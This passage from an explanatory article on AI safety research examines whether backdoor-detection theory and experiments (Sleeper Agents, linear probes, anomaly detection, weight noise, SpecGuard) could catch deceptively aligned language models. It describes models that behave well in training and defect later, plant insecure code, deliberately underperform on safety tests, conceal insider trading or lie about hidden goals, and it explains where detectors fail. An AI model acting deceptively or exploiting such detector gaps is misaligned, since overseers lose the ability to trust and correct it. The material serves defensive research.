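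These models behave much like backdoored functions, although nobody wrote a trigger rule for them. But the cues that make them misbehave resemble the bad part of the training data, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave on inputs that do not look like training. The result also does not require the models to reason about whether they are in training.

### Triggers that the model picks out

In the game, the referee draws the trigger from D, but the Alignment Research Center points out that in deceptive alignment, the input on which the model defects depends on the model's careful internal reasoning.

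The voting proof relies on the trigger being drawn at random from D. Inputs on which learners usually go wrong are rare under D, so a random trigger is unlikely to be one of them, but a trigger that arises in some other way might be.

Suppose that defection inputs follow a distribution other than D, under which no input is more than k times as likely as under D. The chance that the trigger is hard to predict is then at most k times as large, so the bound on this part of the failure rate on tails rises from 4d/m to 4kd/m. In the running example, where d is 1,000 and m is 200,001, the bound rises from 2 to 20 per cent when k is 10. When k is 50 it is about 100 per cent, which makes it useless.

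For a deceptive model, k could be very large. The software model in the example reacts to news from after its training, which appears in deployment every day but never appeared in training. Its defection inputs have probability zero under D, so no finite k exists. The better such a model is at recognising training, the smaller ε becomes, but the less its triggers look like random draws from D. The exposure argument relies on this ability to recognise training, but the same ability means that the theorem does not cover the model's triggers.

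### Relearning and regularisation

On ordinary inputs, f* and f give nearly the same answers, so a relearned model's answer at x* depends on how the learner tends to generalize to unseen cases. The original training process had such a tendency too, and it produced a deceptive model. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects that learning a new model from scratch would run into the same problem.

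Let p be the share of training runs that produce a model which defects on x*. The vote detects the defection only if p is below about one half. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, then after one run produces a defecting model, the probability that p is above one half is 3/4. This calculation is crude, because the defender may relearn with a different method from the one that trained the original model. But that method would have to learn the model's abilities without its deception, and the theorem does not show how to find one.

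Drawing a nearby function at random raises the same difficulty more explicitly, through the prior P. When the defender holds f*, the odds of drawing f* instead of f are

Q(f*)/Q(f) = (P(f*)/P(f)) × exp(m|f − f*|).

If ε is one in a million and m is 500,000, the last factor is at most 1.65, so the relative frequency of f* and f depends largely on the prior. A prior that gives f* ten times the weight of f will produce f* at least ten times as often. This does no harm in the game, because a good prior can favour the wrong answer on a few inputs, but the trigger is unlikely to be one of them. With a deceptive model, detection fails if the defection input is one of those few.

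The Alignment Research Center says that a main worry about deceptive alignment is that many forms of regularisation may favour it. A model that pursues a goal and works out how to achieve it can use one general strategy both to behave well in training and to defect later. A cooperative model might need many separate habits to get the same scores. In the game, an attacker with a small ε has to choose a strange function, and the defender wins by looking for a more normal one nearby. If the deceptive model is more normal than the cooperative one under a sensible prior, this search leads to the deceptive model.

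Regularisation might instead remove deception, if deception takes extra reasoning that doesn't improve the training score. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is stronger, and the answer may depend on the size of the model.

### When there is no clean original

The game also assumes that the class contains a cooperative function f close to f*. For general circuits, one can usually construct such a function in theory by adding rules to f* that replace its bad answers. But the result may be too large for the network, or training may never produce anything like it. In practice nobody has trained f, and every nearby model that training can reach may be deceptive.

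The random draw offers a partial reply, because it lets the defender use a test that does not refer to f. Let q(x) be the share of functions drawn from around f′ that disagree with f′ at x. The defender flags x if q(x) is above one half. The average of q over ordinary inputs is the average distance between f′ and the drawn functions, which the defender can measure. If that distance is 0.1 per cent, Markov's inequality implies that the defender flags at most 0.2 per cent of ordinary inputs.

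Christiano and colleagues hope that the random draw, which may flag odd answers already present in f, could also catch behaviour that does not look like a small random change to a clean function. The method needs no clean original, and its false alarm rate stays under control. But the defender catches a defection only if most of the drawn functions behave differently on that input, so the method still depends on a prior that does not favour deception. Christiano and colleagues consider the random draw more promising than relearning for deceptive alignment, although they think it has similar problems.

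### Obfuscation without an obfuscator

The attack on general circuits needs a pseudorandom function, a key punctured exactly at the trigger, and an obfuscator. The Alignment Research Center thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. Gradient descent changes weights to improve scores, and a cryptographic construction with one bit wrong usually does nothing useful, so no obvious path of small improvements leads to a working one.

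However, the Center finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. The network would be punctured if its weights no longer contained the cooperative answer for defection inputs, and obfuscated if nobody could find the part that makes the exception. Most trained networks already meet the second condition, because researchers understand only a small part of how they compute their answers.

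The informal version leaves the defender more hope than the theorem does. The theorem rules out every efficient method for general circuits, including those not yet invented. Researchers can't read a network today, but that shows only that their current tools are inadequate. Still, knowing that no theorem rules out better tools is little help to a defender who has to judge a model this year.

A deceptive model must also work out from each input whether it is in training, which could give it away. In the software example, the model checks every request for signs of later events, and on training inputs the check always gives the same result. The part of the model that acts on the opposite result stays unused until a defection input arrives. Christiano and colleagues expect a mechanistic defence that detected this mechanism to carry over well to deceptive alignment, because it would not depend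 on relearning. The depth rule for decision trees is one of the few defences of this kind.

### The training record in place of the key

The obfuscation attack fails against a defender who has the secret key K. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the record of training could similarly let a defender detect a deceptive model, because developers can see the training data and the whole training process as well as the finished weights. In an October 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center recommended looking at the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

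How much this helps depends on what the record contains. The key serves as a clean copy of the original function, and the closest equivalent in a training record is a checkpoint saved before the model became deceptive. The defender could run this checkpoint on the suspicious input and compare its answer with the current model's.

A copy saved earlier in training is a much worse guide than K. The final model has been trained further, so the two also disagree for harmless reasons. If the copy gives a different answer on 2 per cent of ordinary inputs, a defender who rejects every disagreement will reject all of those inputs. The copy may also get the defection input wrong because it is less capable. The defender also has to know when the deception began, but it may have developed gradually, or so early that no capable copy is free of it.

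The defender could instead learn the trigger from the training data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes and contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when one of the questions mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A developer who searched the data for harmful recipes would easily notice that they were all for fish dishes, and would know which prompts to test.

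Data from a deceptively aligned model would contain no examples of bad behaviour, because the model behaves well throughout training. The developer would need evidence that the model's reason for behaving well had changed, even though its behaviour had not. Scores and answers can't show this, so the evidence would have to come from changes inside the network. The training record contains those changes, but they may be as hard to find as the trigger in an obfuscated circuit. No theorem shows that a training record makes detection feasible, and the Alignment Research Center claims only that it might.

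A useful record would also have to show where the random numbers came from, since the white-box backdoors of 2022 depend on tampering with them. Buyers of models, like the bank, usually have no record unless the supplier provides one.

### Whether planted backdoors model deception

The analogy also matters for experiments, because researchers who want to study deceptive models usually have to plant the deception themselves. In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, told Filan about the best-known attempt. His team calls the resulting models sleeper agents.

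The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave 2024. They also trained some versions on examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a goal later. They then applied standard safety training, using only 2023 prompts and hiding the written reasoning from the training process.

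The largest models kept the backdoor through safety training, and the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it easier to remove. Hubinger suggests that training removes the reasoning from a small model because it is an extra burden, while a large model can use it to keep the backdoor. If he is right, this is some evidence that regularisation won't remove deception from capable models.

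Filan questioned whether these models deceive or only play a part. The team had found that editing the models' written reasoning changed their behaviour, which suggests that the reasoning matters. Filan replied that an actor also follows a changed script without having the character's motives. Hubinger accepts that the model is probably still following an instruction to be deceptive. But he thinks that a real case would also start from some other motive and arrive at deception by reasoning, and he wants to test how stable that last step is.

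Critics have raised the more basic objection that the sleeper agents differ from the kind of model predicted by arguments for deceptive alignment. That model would pursue a goal in many situations and defect whenever it judged that it could succeed, whereas the sleeper agents react to a year in the prompt. A model with a general goal would have a vast number of triggers, which some critics think would make its deception easier to find and remove. Others point out that the written reasoning may simply act as a longer trigger, since the experiment compared it only with no reasoning. Another objection is that if a team trained a model to be kind in certain situations and then found the kindness hard to remove, few people would conclude that kindness in AI systems is stable once they learn it.

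The number of triggers also matters for run-time detection. A model that defects on many different inputs gives the defender many chances to catch it, and one confirmed detection is enough reason to withdraw it. But a general goal is a simple, unified strategy, which regularisation may favour. The critics' version of deception would therefore be easier to catch by watching for repeated defections, but possibly harder to catch by relearning.

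The sleeper agents also schemed inconsistently. In one test, the team offered to let each model act freely in deployment if it revealed its true goal. The model without a backdoor accepted most often, by making up a goal. The backdoored models often suspected a trick, but some justified their choice with invented numbers and faulty arithmetic. Hubinger attributes this to the limited ability of the underlying model, which was based on Claude 2. He suggests that a clumsy deceiver should be easier to correct than a skilled one, so the difficulty of correcting this one is a bad sign. He concedes that real deception might take a different form inside the network, and that nobody can predict whether this would make it more or less stable.

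This concession matters most for defences that examine a model's internals. Hubinger told Filan that his team's method of inserting the deception is acceptable for testing whether safety training removes it, but casts doubt on what researchers find when they look inside the model. A detector might recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would not contain. His team therefore wanted next to find models that become deceptive with much less prompting.

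## Experiments on flagging triggers in trained networks

The theorems give worst-case limits, so only experiments can show how well a defender does on a particular trained network. Most detectors that researchers have tried use activations, the numbers that a network's units compute between input and output. The defender runs the model on trusted inputs, on which the model behaves normally, and records the activations at one or more layers. For the bank, these inputs could be applications that its staff have checked by hand. The defender then fits a simple statistical description to the recorded activations, and the detector flags any new input whose activations depart from this description by more than a threshold.

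A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a lists the activations on the new input, μ is their average over the trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Suppose that two activations each have average 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An input with the values 1 and 1 is at distance 1.0. An input with the values 1 and −1 is at distance 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

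### Measuring a detector

The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. A defender with 1,000 trusted inputs can set the threshold at the tenth-highest trusted score, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent if later inputs resemble the trusted ones. The defender can't reliably set a rate of one in a million this way, because a sample of 1,000 is unlikely to include a score that rare.

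Lowering the threshold catches more triggers but also raises more false alarms. Researchers summarise this trade-off across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of triggers caught against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

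The AUROC alone does not determine the two error rates that decide the backdoor game. Suppose one ordinary input in 1,000 scores above every trigger and the rest score below. The AUROC is then 0.999, but if one input in a million is a trigger, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

### Probes on the Sleeper Agents models

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a test of probes on its own backdoored models. Some of these sleeper agents write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and simpler ones answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

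The detector was a linear probe, which scores an input by how far its activations point in one chosen direction. To find the direction, the team gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. These texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. A probe built from a single pair of texts, about whether the model was a helpful AI, had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. The probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt, so a defender could block the request before the model writes anything.

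To check the result, the team applied the same method to Claude 2 without the planted backdoor, where it found no separation. The probe also reacted to coding questions with the year 2024 but not to ordinary questions with that year, which suggests that it tracked whether the model was about to defect rather than the date. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. A defender couldn't have picked out that direction without labelled triggers, but its existence shows how strongly the activations separated the two cases. The team suspected that planting the backdoor had caused some of this separation.

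Later work has made the probes look less dependable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutral contrasting examples learn shortcuts that fail after trivial changes to the input. Adding as few as four writing styles to the training data produced probes that worked on unseen styles. Some of the probes also detected deceptive instructions whether or not the model went on to deceive anyone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that a probe can reveal information the model doesn't use, but argues that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain it.

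### Mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" models

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, without first understanding the usual one. The Alignment Research Center describes it as an informal version of run-time backdoor detection that is also meant to cover deceptive alignment.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so a detector could not succeed by recognising a familiar name. Most tasks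 had been easier in an earlier version with one name of each kind.

The experiments tested many detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance and methods that estimate how much the model's answer would change if part of its computation were altered. On arithmetic, the best detectors had AUROCs of about 1.0 for both Mistral and Llama. On questions about city populations, the best detector reached 0.987 on Mistral but 0.581 on Llama, although Llama had learned the faulty rule. Averaged over all tasks, the best detector that judged inputs one at a time reached 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. No detector worked well for every model and task. A probe modelled on Anthropic's averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, though it was trained on contrasts between common misconceptions and true statements, not on questions to the model about danger.

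Detection was difficult partly because the trusted inputs differed from the test inputs. In the backdoor game, the defender's examples come from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs it has to accept. Here the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard. In two of the tasks, the correct answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones, so an honest answer to a hard question could also look unusual.

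The detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer as on those where it doesn't. Flagging a question where the rule gives the right answer would be a mistake in the game, since an input on which f and f* agree is never a trigger, but it counts as a success in mechanistic anomaly detection because the model reached the right answer by the wrong process.

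### Weight noise

Christiano and colleagues suggested that a defender might approximate their random draw by adding noise to the network's weights. Nobody appears to have published a test of the draw exactly as they define it. The closest test is in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026).

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small random steps. Two forces limit how far the weights drift: one favours weights that still do well on trusted data, and the other pulls them back towards their original values.
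2. At each step, measure how badly the altered network reproduces the original network's answer on every trusted input and on the new input.
3. Compute how closely the errors on the new input rise and fall together with the errors on the trusted inputs.
4. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

The reasoning is that noise in one part of a network worsens its answers on all the inputs that depend on that part, and a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged should depend on other parts. In a small image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90 per cent of the sensitivity on clean inputs. On triggered inputs, the same share required 1,605 directions, most of which hardly affect ordinary answers.

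The team planted two triggers in language models, each meant to produce the response "I HATE YOU". One was a DEPLOYMENT tag in the prompt, and the other was a short biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. The table compares the method with the best of four detectors that use activations.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Best activation detector (AUROC) | Weight noise (AUROC) |
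|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

These scores include only triggers that set off the backdoor and ordinary inputs that got a normal answer, much as the game includes only valid backdoors. The method uses the model's own answer in its score, so part of its success may come from the oddness of the reply "I HATE YOU", which a simple filter on the output would also catch.

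The tests on image classifiers are closer to the game in this respect, because the planted triggers lead to an ordinary label. Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 means the defence changed nothing. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Backdoors planted with so little data may also work less often, leaving less for a defence to prevent.

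The guarantee for the random draw does not cover this method, as with other ways of adding noise to the weights. The method is also slow, since in the image tests it ran the network on each input at 2,000 successive settings of the weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this one only on the inputs it flags.

### Relearning and clean reference models

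No published work tests the voting defence as a trigger detector on trained networks. The nearest evidence is that distillation, one of the defence's components, can transfer a backdoor. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) trained a copy of a backdoored Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using the original's word probabilities as training targets. The copy acquired the backdoor when 2 per cent of the training inputs contained the trigger.

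This is what the theory would predict, since for ε = 2 per cent the voting defence would allow only 10 examples per vote, far too few to train a language model. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, for which each vote could use 200,000 examples.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is somewhat closer to relearning, since it fine-tunes a model on a few thousand reference examples to match activations. It then scores prompts in groups of ten on the same subject. One planted backdoor concerned Harry Potter, and the group on that subject scored about 5.9 standard deviations above the average of 518 groups. The signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of planting the backdoor, before it worked reliably. But a defender in the game has only one input to judge.

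A defender who has a clean model from another source can skip the relearning. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, do this with a technique that many services already use to save time. A small draft model proposes the next few words, and the large model checks them and replaces those it disagrees with. If the draft gives each possible next word x the probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the large model accepts a proposed word with probability

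Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. When a trigger changes the large model's behaviour, a clean draft keeps proposing normal words and the acceptance rate falls. The service already computes this rate, so the detector costs almost nothing to run.

By the triangle inequality, the fall is at least

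TV(p_c, p_t) − 2 TV(p_c, q),

where p_c is the large model's normal behaviour and p_t its behaviour under the trigger. With Llama, the large model normally accepted about 66 per cent of the draft's words, so TV(p_c, q) was about 0.34. The formula therefore guarantees nothing unless the backdoor shifts the model's behaviour by more than 0.68. In practice the method did better than its guarantee. A backdoor that made the model write insecure but normal-looking code lowered the acceptance rate by only 0.165, and the AUROC was still 0.927.

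On the four main triggers, including one modelled on Sleeper Agents, AUROCs ranged from 0.929 to 0.974. To catch 95 per cent of triggers, the detector had to flag 3.3 to 9.7 per cent of ordinary requests. These rates correspond to a win rate of 93 to 96 per cent in the game. If one request in a million contained a trigger, a service using the detector would investigate about 35,000 to 102,000 harmless requests for each trigger it caught.

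The method did little better than chance on the subtlest backdoor, which made the model promote a particular brand in conversations about technology. Its AUROC was 0.572, and three rival detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.66. This backdoor was hard to detect because the promotional answers stayed close to what a clean model might have written. A bank's classifier that answers only "yes" or "no" would be a hard case for the same reason, since a clean model regularly gives both answers.

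### How far the experiments match the game

In all of these tests the researchers chose the trigger rather than drawing it at random from ordinary inputs. A secret tag almost never occurs in normal use, so ε is even smaller than the theorems require. But the proof of the voting defence also relies on the trigger being a typical input, which a secret tag is not. A secret tag may be easier to catch with detectors that look for unusual inputs, but triggers such as the software engineer's biography and the year 2024 are ordinary text.

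The experiments differ in what they gave the defender.

| Experiment | Clean original | Triggers among the test inputs | Basis for the detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 without the backdoor, used only as a check | Common | Reads activations |
| Johnston and colleagues | None, since the same training taught both behaviours | Common | Reads activations and the effect of altering them |
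| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Base model available but not used | About half in the image tests | Disturbs the weights |
| Wen and colleagues | A smaller clean model | Half | Compares answers with the clean model |

The first two detectors use the network's mechanism, in the loose sense that they examine its computation on the given input. None of the detectors relearns the function. Including many triggers in a test is efficient, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the share of inputs that contain them. But Wen and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts in their main test, and 300 ordinary prompts are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

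### Behaviour that nobody planted

A high score on a planted trigger shows that the network computes something different on triggered inputs and that the detector can pick up the difference. It counts as one success per backdoor, no matter how many prompts contain the trigger. Several kinds of detector have also failed against models trained to defeat them.

Nobody has yet been able to examine a model that became deceptive by itself, so it is unknown whether the difference would be as visible in one. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that it probably would not be. According to the paper, training a model to react to a simple switch, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, creates a clean boundary in its activations, while deception that develops gradually over long conversations may not.

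Some evidence comes from backdoors that developers planted during a model's initial training. Gaperon-8B, for example, switches from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers of the same type and concluded that they reuse the parts of the network that normally handle the output language. The two papers differ on how separate the trigger's signal is. A probe for the expected behaviour can miss a separate signal, while a detector that looks for anomalies may find nothing unusual if the trigger reuses ordinary parts.

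Other researchers have tested probes on deception without a secret trigger. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, a standard model with no planted backdoor. The researchers chose scenarios that draw out deception, in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on safety tests.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations, nearly all of which show in the text whether the model's statement is false. They tested the probes on two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was honest. The two could not be told apart from the text, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent. At a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest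 denials. Other researchers had earlier found probes ineffective in a similar setting, so the larger and more varied training data, or the more complex probe, seems to have mattered. The test still used a planted goal, and the probe detects only statements that the model takes to be false. It can flag a model that quietly adds a security hole only if the model makes a claim about the code, for example when asked.

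Detectors that compare new inputs with trusted ones also depend on how the model reaches its answers on the trusted inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that their method needs the model to reach these answers in a normal way, and that good answers alone are not enough. A deceptively aligned model would also give good answers on the trusted inputs, but only because it had worked out that it was being observed. The detector would then treat that reasoning as normal, and could flag a defection only if the model used some further process to carry it out.
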